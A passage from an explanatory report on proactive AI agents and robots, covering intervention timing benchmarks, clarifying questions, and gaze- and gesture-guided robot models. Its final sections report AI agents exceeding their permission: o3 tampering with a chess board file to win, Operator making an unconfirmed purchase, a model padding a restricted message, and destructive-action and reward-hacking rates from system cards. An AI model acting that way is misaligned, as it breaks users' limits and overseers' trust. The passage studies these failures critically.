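With reasoning, Step-Audio-R1 is slightly more accurate than Qwen3-Omni, at 79.3% against 78.7%. But Qwen3-Omni is more cautious. It catches 74.2% of cues and responds needlessly in 16.9% of the moments that don't call for help. Using the teapot values, where needed help adds 10 and a needless response subtracts 20, Qwen3-Omni averages 2.0 per moment and Step-Audio-R1 only 1.5 if half of all moments call for help. Neither would suit an ordinary day, when few moments do. Qwen3-Omni would do more harm than good unless at least 31% of moments called for help. If a needless response subtracted only 2, that share would drop to about 4%, so an agent that can interrupt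 gently doesn't need to be nearly as accurate.

HALO tests both whether an agent should have spoken and whether people would accept its help. It ran ten models through 400 invented scenarios with simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and payment apps. At various points, each model could look things up and then do nothing, alert the user, prepare something such as a draft, or carry out an action such as a payment. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 of the responses and counted silence as correct when nothing was needed. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.9% of the time. Of all rejected responses, 61.2% came too early or went too far.

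Much of Gemini 3.8 Flash's advantage came from staying silent more often. It did so in 30% of cases, compared with 4% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Pei and colleagues compared the two models at the same 623 moments, the older model's extra interventions increased acceptable help by 5.9 percentage points but reduced acceptable silence by 20.7 points. Counting only missed help would have hidden this loss. Qwen3.8-27B almost never stayed silent, so it never did so wrongly, but people accepted only 55% of its responses.

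An agent can do a lot of work before staying silent. When Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly did nothing, it had run an average of 16.7 commands, slightly more than it ran before an acceptable intervention. An agent can sometimes look something up instead of asking a question, which takes none of the user's attention. Among responses that only alerted the user, people accepted 59% of those where the model had read relevant records or files, and 41% of the others. The gap shrank to about nine percentage points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moments, and it may exist because better models look things up more often.

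An agent could act at the right time and still fail by exceeding its permission. In one HALO scenario, the stored instructions allowed a message with only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected its message as excessive.

Only one person judged each response, and the annotators had broadly similar backgrounds. The scenarios also reset each time, so HALO can't measure how someone would feel about the fifth reminder of the day. The preference for restraint held across all ten domains, but people in other households might want the agent to step in more or less often.

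### Good scores without good timing

Continuous tests can give a substantial score to an agent that has learned little about when to speak. In the EgoProactive contest, a model watches someone do a practical task and decides about every eight seconds whether to interrupt. The official score averages two F1 values, one for interrupting and one for staying silent. In Umapathi's comparison, a model that never spoke scored 0.31 and one that always interrupted scored 0.35, while the winning model in the large division scored 0.72. During development, Umapathi used the geometric mean of the two F1 values because it is zero for both extremes.

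The winning method decided whether to speak separately from what to say. The model output "yes" or "no", and software compared the probability of "yes" with a threshold that the designer can adjust after training. Horvitz's rule could be used to set that threshold if the probabilities are accurate. The model also needed a record of its recent interruptions, because without one it interrupted after every segment. Model size mattered little, since the winner, with 4.5 billion parameters, beat an entry with 27 billion.

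Chen found that a timer could outscore published systems on part of the Ego-MC-Bench cooking test. Every five seconds, a model being tested must report whether the current step is finished and whether the cook has made a mistake. Chen's timer doesn't use the video. It reports a mistake 25 seconds into every step and marks the step complete at 30 seconds. Its F1 for mistakes was 0.373, while no published system had scored above 0.27. The timer scores well because the benchmark accepts reports within 15 seconds of the annotated mistake, and a report at 25 seconds is often close enough.

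The timer is useless as an assistant, because it raises alarms so constantly that it gets no credit for any step completed without a mistake. But Chen also tried many other rules that ignored the video, each with a different balance between alarms and correct confirmations. For every published result on that benchmark's per-step test, some combination of these rules did at least as well on both measures.

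To make a model rely on the images, Chen trained it on pairs of moments from the same recording, each the same number of seconds into a step. The cook had finished the step or made a mistake in only one of the two moments, so the model could not use elapsed time to tell them apart. After training on 209 videos, a small model confirmed 59.0% of mistake-free steps on time in Ego-MC-Bench, up from 14.4%. On the other benchmark, QICD, a version of the model confirmed 41.2% of such steps on time with the correct video but only 13.4% with the wrong one, so it was using the images.

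False alarms remained a problem because the model checks for mistakes so often. It raised false alarms in only 7.3% of checks, but these affected 26.5% of the mistake-free steps in QICD. The model also caught only 18% of mistakes in Ego-MC-Bench. In a sample of 25 alarms credited with correct timing, only nine were for the right mistake.

A fairer measure of timing would include what the user gains and loses. Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) did this in *Great! The Next Step Is* for an assistant that gives instructions through a headset. They used 1,179 recorded steps from tasks such as making a badge. In the recordings, people had to ask for each new instruction. They measured how much waiting a model could have saved and how often it would have moved on too soon.

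| Method | Possible time saved | Steps where it moved on too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, watching video | 45.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimating when to check again | 31.9% | 11.0% |
| Timer set to an expert's time plus 10 seconds | 23.6% | 18.7% |

The model that used video had the highest conventional accuracy, but it would have given the next instruction too early in almost half the steps. Few of the methods beat a simple timer. The study had no live users and leaves open when an assistant should move on, ask "are you ready?" or wait.

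Each intervention may have more than one correct moment, so even a careful test may be wrong to assume just one. *FLUID* (2026) proposes a window for each intervention that opens at the first sign of need and closes when help is no longer useful, and the score varies within that window. For the teapot, the window for "Shall I make tea?" might open when the guest sits down and close when the wearer reaches for the kettle. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) keeps an agent's contribution to a group chat fixed and compares its timing with the timing participants preferred.

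### How long a clarifying question stays useful

An agent can also ask too late, after it has done work that the answer makes useless. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested this with 84 software tasks that lacked important details. They supplied the missing detail at different points, measured as a percentage of the actions the agent normally took with full instructions. The agent could not ask for it, so the results measure the benefit of the answer without accounting for the disruption of asking.

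The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

| Task and missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools, goal | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Using online tools, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
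| Repairing code, goal | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Repairing code, input | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Office work, goal | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Office work, input | 19 | 23 | 25 | 21 | 29 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a task, and that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The tool tasks support the conclusion about goals. They took only 6 to 20 actions, so one wrong choice at the start could waste most of the work. But in code repair, late answers about both goals and inputs still helped a good deal. The clearest harm from an answer was a fall from 33% to 25% for inputs in the tool tasks, or about two cases out of 28. The evidence that earlier clarification is usually better is therefore much stronger than the evidence that late clarification is worse than none.

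The researchers explain the decline by how much of the work depends on the missing detail. If V is what the answer would have been worth at the start, and K is the share of actions so far that depended on it, the answer is now worth at most

V(1 − K)

In the kitchen, knowing which drink the wearer wants raises the expected result from 4 to 10, so the answer is worth 6 at the start. If half the robot's actions so far have committed it to tea, the answer is worth at most 3. Once more than five-sixths of its actions have, the answer is worth less than the 1 that asking subtracts from the result.

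Gulati and colleagues also let three models from late 2025 decide whether to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions, spread over the same seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The timing of an answer made little difference in these office tasks, so the researchers' criticism that no model asked at the best time is weak. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, perhaps because of the questions they asked or other differences between the models.

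The choice between tea and coffee is a goal, so the robot should settle it before opening a tin. It can wait until the tea is ready to pour to find out whether the sister takes milk. If the wearer is on the phone, the robot can put the kettle on and ask when the call ends, because both drinks need hot water.

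## How inferred intent becomes action by robots and software

When the phone call ends, the wearer tells the robot to make tea. The robot now has a goal, but it still has to find the teapot, grip the handle and pour hot water without knocking over the cups. A software agent similarly has to turn "order more tea" into clicks on a shop's website. Either can fail even with the right goal. Yan and colleagues' phone agent completed fewer than half of its tasks even when they gave it the user's true intention.

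### From an image to a movement

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by repeating a short cycle. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) describes this cycle for π0, a widely used model.

1. The model divides each camera image into patches, for instance a grid of 16 by 16, and turns each of the 256 patches into a token. It also turns the words of the instruction into tokens and encodes the robot's joint angles and gripper position.
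2. A network relates the tokens to one another through attention, which means that it calculates how much weight each token should give to the others. After good training, the instruction "pick up the teapot" gives most weight to the patches that show the teapot.
3. An action module uses the result to produce the next 50 small movements as one sequence.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new images and starts again.

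Many action modules start from random noise and turn it into a movement. To train one by a method called flow matching, developers take a movement *a* from a demonstration and some random numbers ε, and mix them:

a_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τa

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The module receives the mixture, the encoded images and the instruction, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. On the robot there is no demonstration, so the module starts with fresh noise and turns it into a movement in a few steps, each in the direction it predicts.

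Suppose the gripper should move 8 centimetres to the right and the random starting value is −4. The direction is 8 − (−4) = 12. If the module predicts this perfectly and takes four equal steps, the value goes from −4 to −1, 2, 5 and 8. A real module does this for every joint and all 50 movements at once. Its predictions are imperfect, so it makes a new one at each step.

Noise is useful because a task often has several good solutions. The robot could lift the teapot by its handle or with a hand on each side. A module trained with squared error to output one movement directly would learn the average of the two, just as a model trained on emotion ratings learns the average rating. That average movement might miss the handle. Different starting noise can instead lead to different complete grasps. Other VLA models output movements as tokens, one after another, as a language model outputs words.

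### When a description is not enough

A VLA model can move well and still pick up the wrong object. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose VLA model, to hand over cups, bread and fruit from groups of two or three similar objects. The robot received the most specific description available, such as a red patterned cup with a white lid. In tests with familiar objects, it reached for the right one in 34% of trials. Random guessing would be right a third to half of the time, so the descriptions barely helped, if at all.

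The researchers also tested RoboGround and ControlVLA, two methods that pass the description to a separate model, which marks the described object for the robot. RoboGround reached for the right familiar cup in 96% of trials, so the descriptions of cups contained enough information and the plain VLA model failed to use it. But with familiar bread, RoboGround was right only 36% of the time and ControlVLA 40%. The plain model had learned from only about 50 demonstrations per group of objects, and might have used the descriptions better if it had learned from more.

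### Gaze2Act: choosing the object by looking at it

Zuo and colleagues let a person wearing Aria research glasses choose an object by looking at it. The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, has its own camera, which views the scene from a different position, so the gaze point in the glasses' image doesn't directly give the object's position in the robot's image.

When the wearer says a keyword, the system outlines the object at the gaze point in the wearer's image. It then outlines every object in the robot's image. An image model turns the appearance of each outlined region into a list of numbers, f, and the system chooses the region k whose list is most like that of the object the wearer looked at:

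chosen region = argmax over k of cos(f_wearer, f_k)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. If the part of the object matters, as when someone wants a hammer picked up by its neck, the system repeats the comparison inside the chosen region to find the spot that best matches the area around the gaze point. The method needs no markers on the counter and no calibration between the cameras. But because the match depends largely on appearance, it is better at telling a blue cup from a pink one than at telling apart two identical tins. The tests used similar but not identical objects.

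The system passes this choice to the VLA model in two ways. It outlines the object on the robot's camera image, adding a bright spot on the matched part when that part matters. It also encodes the object's position and appearance as an extra token, which goes straight to the action module. This extra connection has no effect at the start of training, so it can't disrupt what the model has already learned, and its influence grows as the model learns to use it. The spoken instruction can then be as general as "hand over the outlined object".

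The drawing and the token both help, but which helps more depends on the task. In 60 trials of putting one of several pieces of bread into one of several bowls, the plain model succeeded 17 times, compared with 34 with the drawing alone, 40 with the token alone and 55 with both. The drawing helped more than the token with gripping a hammer by a particular part, where the plain model succeeded 15 times, compared with 28 with the drawing alone, 19 with the token alone and 39 with both.

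In the main test, the robot attempted each of 15 tasks 50 times per method. All four methods used the same underlying model and demonstrations. The table gives the average success rate, counting an attempt as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

| Type of task | Words only | RoboGround | ControlVLA | Gaze2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 27% | 61% | 46% | 94% |
| New objects | 26% | 47% | 57% | 87% |
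| Transparent objects | 19% | 28% | 35% | 85% |
| An object and a place to put it | 22% | 33% | 43% | 89% |
| A particular part of a hammer | 21% | 25% | 25% | 65% |
| A cup, to hand over or pour from | 21% | 37% | 41% | 84% |
| All 15 tasks | 23.2% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 83.5% |

Gaze2Act had the highest success rate on every task except the one with familiar cups. Verbal instructions were enough for that task, and RoboGround succeeded in one more of the 50 trials than Gaze2Act.

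Some of Gaze2Act's lead over ControlVLA comes from better movements rather than better inference of what the wearer wanted. On the ten tasks that involved whole objects, Gaze2Act reached for the right object in 93% of trials and finished the task in 89%. ControlVLA reached for the right object in 68% and finished in 46%. Gaze2Act therefore completed about 96% of the trials in which it reached for the right object, and ControlVLA about 68%.

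The robot did much worse when the wearer changed the target after the robot had started moving. The wearer looked at a different cup and repeated the keyword, while the instruction stayed the same. Gaze2Act handed over the new cup in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 for RoboGround and 5 for ControlVLA. With so few trials, its true success rate could be from about 30% to 64%. This is a serious weakness because people often change their minds in a kitchen.

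Zuo and colleagues describe gaze as a continuous signal, but the system uses it to choose a target only when the wearer says the keyword. It then tracks the chosen object until the next keyword. Deliberate triggers like this reduce the Midas touch problem, and this one also lets the wearer look elsewhere while the robot works. But if the wearer happens to glance at the kettle while saying the keyword, the system will still select the kettle. Zuo and colleagues concede that gaze may wander for reasons unrelated to the task, and that the match between the two views may fail when something blocks the object or the wearer's head moves quickly.

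### GazeVLA: predicting where a person would look

A robot can also learn from other people's gaze without reading the user's. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLA*, trained a model on more than 150 million frames of egocentric video, with recordings of hand movements and gaze. Because gaze leads the hand, it marks what a person is about to do next. At run time, nobody wears an eye tracker. The model looks at the scene from the robot's camera, predicts the point where a person doing the task would look, and then plans a movement that takes this point into account:

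π(a, i | s, o, l) = π(i | o, l) × π(a | i, s, o, l)

In this formula, π is the probability the model assigns, o is the camera image, l is the instruction and s is the position of the robot's joints. The intention i is a single gaze point in the image, and a is the next sequence of movements. The model first uses the image and the instruction to estimate how likely each gaze point is. It then adds a gaze point to its inputs to estimate how likely each sequence of movements is. This splits a hard prediction into two easier ones. It also lets the robot learn from human video, because a person and a robot can look at the same teapot even though their hands move differently.

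GazeVLA models the "intention" of a typical person doing the task, whereas Gaze2Act uses the gaze of the person making the request. If the wearer says "Can you get that ready?" while looking at a small tin behind the teapot, GazeVLA has no access to that glance and will probably predict that a person would look at the teapot.

On six tasks with real robots, including stacking blocks and typing on a keyboard, GazeVLA's success rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of π0.5, the strongest baseline. On a simulated benchmark, it averaged 49%, compared with 43% for the best of three other methods.

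Most of the model's ability to cope with new situations seems to come from its initial training on human video rather than from predicting gaze. In a pick-and-place task, the full model succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, and a version that skipped gaze prediction succeeded in 16. Against unfamiliar backgrounds, the full model succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and the version without gaze prediction in 5, while a version without the initial training on human video never succeeded.

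The researchers also replaced the predicted point with other points while the robot collected fruit in a basket. The robot succeeded 65% of the time with either the model's own predictions or real human gaze, 50% with points from a general vision-language model, 40% with no point and 25% with random points. Real gaze probably had no advantage because the instruction already specified what the robot should do. Random points led to less success than no point, which shows that the model acts on the point it receives. Predicting the point also takes time, which Li and colleagues say could be a problem when a scene changes quickly.

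Pani and Yang use gaze only during training. They use another model to estimate where people would look in robot recordings, and penalise the vision-language-action (VLA) model when its attention differs from that estimate. On one set of simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. The trained model doesn't predict a gaze point, so it runs as fast as before but gives people no such prediction to check.

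### GIVE: pointing at an object and asking for it

Gestures can show a robot both which object a person means and when to act. In *GIVE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the π0.5 model to a task that uses gestures for both purposes. A person points at a peach, a mango or a carrot. A two-armed robot picks it up, holds it until the person offers an open palm, then places it in the hand.

Software finds the joints of the person's hand in the robot's image, draws the hand's skeleton and extends a line from the index finger into the scene. When the hand has been still for one second, a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, describes the gesture and writes an instruction, such as to pick up the target object and wait for the next gesture. The instruction never names the object, because the model might name the wrong one. The robot uses the line to identify the object and the instruction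 to determine which stage of the task it is in.

The table shows how many of 30 trials reached each stage.

| Added to the image and instruction | Moved toward the right object | Grasped it | Responded to the open palm | Delivered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Hand skeleton | 56.7% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Skeleton and pointing line | 70.0% | 60.0% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
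| Skeleton, line and written description | 86.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The line helped the robot find the object, but many of the robots that had grasped the right fruit didn't respond to the open palm until they also had the text. In a separate test of Gemini alone, drawing the skeleton and line raised its accuracy in naming the target from 40% to 90%. It recognised the gesture about equally well with or without them.

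The plain model's score of zero may exaggerate the benefit. In another test, which covered only finding and grasping the fruit, the plain model succeeded in 19 of 45 trials and GIVE in 40. GIVE also did better with new people, moving toward the right object in 8 of 10 trials with one person and 6 of 10 with another, compared with 1 and 0 for the plain model. GIVE made mistakes when the hand was very far from the objects, because the line has a fixed length and contains no depth information.

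The system took about 7 milliseconds to find the hand and 4.65 seconds to get a description from Gemini, which it requests only once per stage. The VLA model then took 3.4 seconds to produce each sequence of movements, and the robot took 3.2 seconds to carry it out. If these two steps run one after the other, about 6.6 seconds pass between one look at the scene and the next, and the robot can't respond to a person's change of mind until the next look.

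### RoboOmni: requests that nobody addresses to the robot

People often reveal what they want while talking to each other. In *RoboOmni*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to listen to a conversation, infer a request, talk to the people and move a robot arm. In one example, a daughter mentions over a family hot pot that a new friend is like her mother, who loves egg dumplings. A woman then asks for a little of what she likes, and the robot has to recognise her as the mother to know that she wants egg dumplings. In another, the family plans to cook fish balls when the doorbell rings, so the robot has to hear the bell.

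RoboOmni takes in sound without transcribing it first, so it can use cues such as a reluctant tone or two people talking at once. Few recordings pair such conversations with robot movements, so the researchers built OmniAction, a dataset of 141,162 examples. They started with 74,645 robot recordings, each with a plain instruction such as "put lid on pot or pan". Language models wrote family conversations that implied the instruction, and the researchers turned these into audio with more than 5,000 synthetic voices and 2,400 sound effects.

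In simulation, RoboOmni completed 85.6% of tasks. The best alternative was NORA, a vision-language-action model given a transcript of the conversation. Wang and colleagues report its overall score as 25.9%, although its results for the four groups of tasks average 34.4%.

The RoboOmni paper attributes much of the model's lead over transcript-based models to the tone and timing that a transcript loses, but its detailed results suggest another cause. NORA, a transcript-based model, did worse with perfect transcripts than with ones from a speech recogniser. It also averaged 41% when the request depended on a sound it could not hear, and 38% for ordinary two-person conversations in which the words were enough. Its main problem was probably that it had been trained on short commands, whereas RoboOmni had been trained on family conversations like those in the test. When people recorded direct spoken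 commands, RoboOmni's lead over the best transcript-based model, π0, narrowed to 76.6% against 73.8%.

In a separate test of recognising what people wanted, RoboOmni scored 88.9%, compared with 55.6% for GPT-4o when given a transcript. All the scores are multiples of one eighteenth, so the test may have had as few as 18 cases.

In most of the published examples, RoboOmni asks before it acts. After the doorbell rings, for instance, it asks whether it should put the fish ball in the pot, and it moves only when someone agrees. In one example it starts at once, after a grandmother says "Let's add some beef balls." It is reasonable to confirm an inferred request and act immediately on a stated one. But RoboOmni learned to ask from its training conversations, and the same network decides whether to ask and when to start moving, with no separate rule to stop it from skipping the question. The RoboOmni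 paper also describes successful trials on a real arm, using speech from ten volunteers, but gives no success rate for them.

Asking questions aloud was not yet standard in such models in mid-2026. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which describes a robot model that combines vision, language, video and action, lists spoken instructions and requests for clarification as future work.

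### VisionClaw: from camera glasses to a software agent

An agent that works through apps doesn't need a module to control a robot arm, because another program can operate the apps for it. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects three existing parts. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses send sound and about one compressed image a second through a phone to Gemini Live, a model that listens and speaks in real time. Gemini can answer simple questions itself, but its instructions require it to pass anything else, including searches and questions about the past, to OpenClaw as a short written task, such as "add eggs to my shopping list". OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can browse the web, send messages and control devices, reports back to Gemini, which tells the wearer the result.

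In a laboratory study, 12 people did four tasks with each of three systems: VisionClaw, OpenClaw on a phone with no camera, and the glasses with Gemini but no agent. With the glasses alone, they had to finish each task by hand, and with the phone agent, they had to describe what was in front of them. The table gives the average time and the share of people who succeeded.

| Task | VisionClaw | Glasses without agent | Agent without camera |
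|---|---|---|---|
| Save the details of a receipt | 102 s, 58% | 149 s, 100% | 128 s, 100% |
| Draft an email to the author of a printed paper | 106 s, 83% | 216 s, 100% | 131 s, 67% |
| Look up a book and add it to a cart if well reviewed | 93 s, 100% | 89 s, 92% | 101 s, 92% |
| Control a light bulb | 41 s, 100% | 86 s, 100% | 32 s, 100% |

Across the four tasks, VisionClaw took 37% less time than the glasses alone and 13% less than the phone agent. In pairwise comparisons for each task, it was statistically significantly faster only than the glasses alone, and only for the email and light bulb tasks. People also reported less mental effort and frustration with it. But VisionClaw recorded the receipt correctly for only seven of the 12 people, while everyone succeeded with each of the other systems, and getting the total right matters more than saving 26 seconds over the phone agent. Liu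 and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of capturing small print, and the low frame rate and heavy compression probably made this harder.

Four of the researchers then used VisionClaw in their daily lives for 5 to 19 days each. They made 555 requests in 25.8 hours of use, and 39% used the camera. The median wait for a response was 12.2 seconds. They minded the wait less than they would have on a phone, because they could keep brushing their teeth or cooking.

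Without a screen, the four participants in the VisionClaw study often couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed silently. One called giving VisionClaw a command a "lottery". They trusted it with small jobs but checked purchases and important emails on a screen. Since all four had helped build the system, they probably tolerated more failures than other people would. VisionClaw acts only when someone speaks to it, so the study didn't test unprompted help.

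### One model or several modules

RoboOmni uses one trained network to turn sound and images into movement, whereas VisionClaw passes written tasks between separate programs. The other designs fall in between. Gaze2Act and GIVE use separate software to work out which object the person means, and a VLA model to move the robot. GazeVLA is a single model, but it produces a gaze point before the movement.

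A single model can respond faster than a pipeline of separate modules. RoboOmni took 49% as long to respond as a pipeline that transcribed speech and passed the text to another VLA model, because transcription took most of the pipeline's time. A pipeline can save time by calling its slowest module rarely, as GIVE does with Gemini, but then it acts on an old description until the next call.

Information can be lost between modules because each receives only what the previous one passes on. If Gemini misreads a receipt and writes the wrong total into the task, OpenClaw may carry out the task correctly and still file the wrong total. Pairing modules can also fail in a related way. When Wang and colleagues paired a planning model with separate VLA models, the planner sometimes wrote commands that the VLA models could not carry out. RoboOmni did better than all these pairs. VisionClaw's designers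 had a similar problem with speech. Converting it to text and back made the experience so much worse that they switched to a model that handles sound directly.

Mistakes are easier to trace in a pipeline, as in late fusion, than in a single network. A pipeline's log might show that the speech was recognized correctly, the chosen object was the teapot and the written task was "make coffee". A single network spreads the corresponding information over thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. Attention maps help a little because they show which parts of the image received weight, but a robot can attend to the teapot and still be about to do the wrong thing with it.

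The systems differ in what a person could check before the action and how they could correct it.

| System | What there is to check | How a person can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze2Act | The outline on the robot's image | Look at another object and repeat the keyword |
| GazeVLA | The predicted gaze point | Replace the point, as the researchers did in tests |
| GIVE | The pointing line and the written description | Keep the palm closed so that the robot holds on to the object |
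| RoboOmni | The spoken question, when there is one | Answer "no" |
| VisionClaw | The task that Gemini writes | Check the result on a screen |

Most of these checks work only if the designer makes them visible. The wearer can't correct an outline that exists only in the robot's memory, and VisionClaw's users often saw a mistake only after the agent had finished.

A check between modules can offset some of the errors a pipeline adds. Suppose that hearing the request, choosing the goal and carrying it out each succeed independently 95% of the time. All three succeed in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. If the robot announces its goal and the user corrects four out of five wrong ones, choosing the goal becomes 99% reliable and the total rises to about 89%. The gain is larger when choosing the goal is the weakest step, as when someone says only "get that ready".

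Separate modules also suit Horvitz's rule for when to act, which needs a probability for each goal. A goal module can output 0.80 for tea and 0.16 for coffee, and ordinary software can then decide to ask the user which they want. A flow-matching action module outputs one movement, without a probability for each goal. A designer could run it several times from different noise and see whether the movements head for different objects, though none of these papers describes doing so. This check could miss uncertainty about the goal, because the arm may move toward the kettle in the same way for tea and for coffee.

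A designer can keep a single model and still put a check outside it. For example, a separate program could hold the arm still until the wearer confirms, whatever the network outputs. Such a program works best if the model first outputs its goal as text, because a rule such as "don't use the good china" is much easier to apply to a sentence than to 50 joint movements.

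## What goes wrong when an agent acts on a mistaken inference

If a robot carries a full pot of tea to the counter and the user says, "That's not what I meant," the robot may have chosen the wrong object or misjudged what the user wanted done with it. It may also have understood the goal but reached it in a way the user dislikes, or acted before the user had decided anything.

### Five kinds of mistake

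A robot that brings the tray of cups when the wearer meant the teapot has misidentified what the wearer was referring to. The plain model in the Gaze2Act tests often made this mistake when it had only a verbal description. People can usually see the mistake at once if the object is in front of them, but it is easier to miss in software, where the wrong edition of a book looks much like the right one in a shopping cart.

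An agent can identify the right object but infer the wrong goal. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The assistant has found the right desktop, and deleting the files does tidy it. A robot could make the same kind of mistake by filling a teapot that its user wanted wrapped as a present.

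An agent can infer a user's goal correctly and still pursue it by means the user doesn't want. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The older o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of its 123 runs. Most people who ask someone to win at chess assume they don't need to add "by the rules". But the experiment was set up so that the models could win only by cheating, so the 88% figure is weak evidence of how often o3 would cheat at ordinary work.

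An agent may treat a passing wish as a decision. For example, a user might tell her sister, "I'd love to be rid of this old teapot," and her robot might then put it out with the rubbish. Documented cases are hard to find, and the design of current systems may be one reason. Ram and colleagues found that these systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm commitments. The log of such a system would show a correctly recognised wish and an action that fulfilled it, with nothing to mark the action as a mistake.

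Finally, an agent can make a decision that the user has not yet made. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase, but this time it bought a dozen without asking, for $31.43 including delivery and other charges. Fowler had not yet decided whether to buy, from which shop or at what total cost.

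Some of these mistakes begin when an agent treats text or sound from its surroundings, such as a line from a television programme, as an expression of the user's wishes.

### How errors add up

Suppose a request passes through four stages, in which the agent identifies the object, infers the goal, decides whether to act and carries out the action. If each stage is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all four are right in

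0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or about 81% of cases. The four people who used VisionClaw in their daily lives made an average of 10.1 requests a day, according to Liu and colleagues. At 81%, nearly two of those would go wrong every day. To get the whole chain right 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a noisy kitchen or a badly fitted eye tracker can upset several stages at once. Overlapping errors spoil fewer requests, but the chain would still be right at most 95% of the time, even if all the errors fell on the same requests. If no two errors fell on the same request, it would be right 80% of the time, which is close to the figure for independent errors.

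The calculation also treats every failure as equally serious. *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026), points out that a person can retry after a wrong answer, whereas a false memory, an unauthorised purchase or a failed handover by a robot can affect the wearer and others long afterwards. An early mistake can also cause later stages to do damage even when they work correctly. For example, a robot that misidentifies the tin and then brews the tea perfectly uses up the wrong tea. If it stores its guess as a fact, the mistake will bias its next inference too.

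### Why an inferred goal is hard to contest

If the wearer says "boil a litre of water" and the robot boils half a litre, she can compare the result with her instruction. If she says "get that ready" and the robot makes tea because of a glance she may not remember, she has much less to compare the result with, and she can't easily show that the glance meant nothing. She also can't tell whether the robot misunderstood her or understood her and carried out the task badly, so she may correct the wrong thing, for example by repeating the request more clearly when the robot had heard it correctly.

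Ram and colleagues found that few systems represent the user's intent in a form that a person can inspect, revise and reuse.

Studies of these agents usually measure whether the task succeeded or whether people liked the help, but seldom how often people noticed a wrong inference. The best evidence on noticing comes from psychology. In an experiment published in 2010, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked 180 supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams and between two teas. They then secretly gave shoppers the sample they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

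Shoppers don't expect a market stall to swap the jars, while someone who knows that a robot is guessing may check more carefully. But these shoppers had stated a preference moments earlier, which someone using an agent that infers goals may never have done.

In the VisionClaw laboratory study, five people ended up without a correct note of a paper receipt they had been given. Some may have trusted the note without checking it, and others may have seen the error but failed to fix it.

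Users who notice a wrong inference don't always correct it. Some of Satori's users ignored a wrong prediction and carried on with the task. An agent that estimates its accuracy from user corrections will therefore overestimate it. If 20% of its inferences are wrong, and users notice half of those and correct half of the ones they notice, they will correct only 5% of all its inferences, and it will appear to be right 95% of the time.

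### How often agents exceed what people asked for

Developers publish some of the evidence in system cards, which report how a model behaved in testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of misalignment. It also covered reward hacking, in which a model passes the test for success without achieving the task's purpose.

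*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for destructive actions. One test used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and supplied the beginning of the model's output for it to continue.

| Evidence | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chess test | Tampering with the game | o3: 88% of runs; o1-preview: 36% (attempts) |
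| Anthropic's test of destructive actions | Failures of any kind | Claude Opus 4.5: 25.0%; Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Anthropic's harder test in Claude Code | Destructive behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6: 40–48%; Mythos Preview: 18–25% |
| Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview | Getting around a restriction | Below 0.01% of completions |

Newer models did much better on Anthropic's tests, but the same model failed less than 1% of the time in one test and around a fifth of the time in another. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the situation tested.

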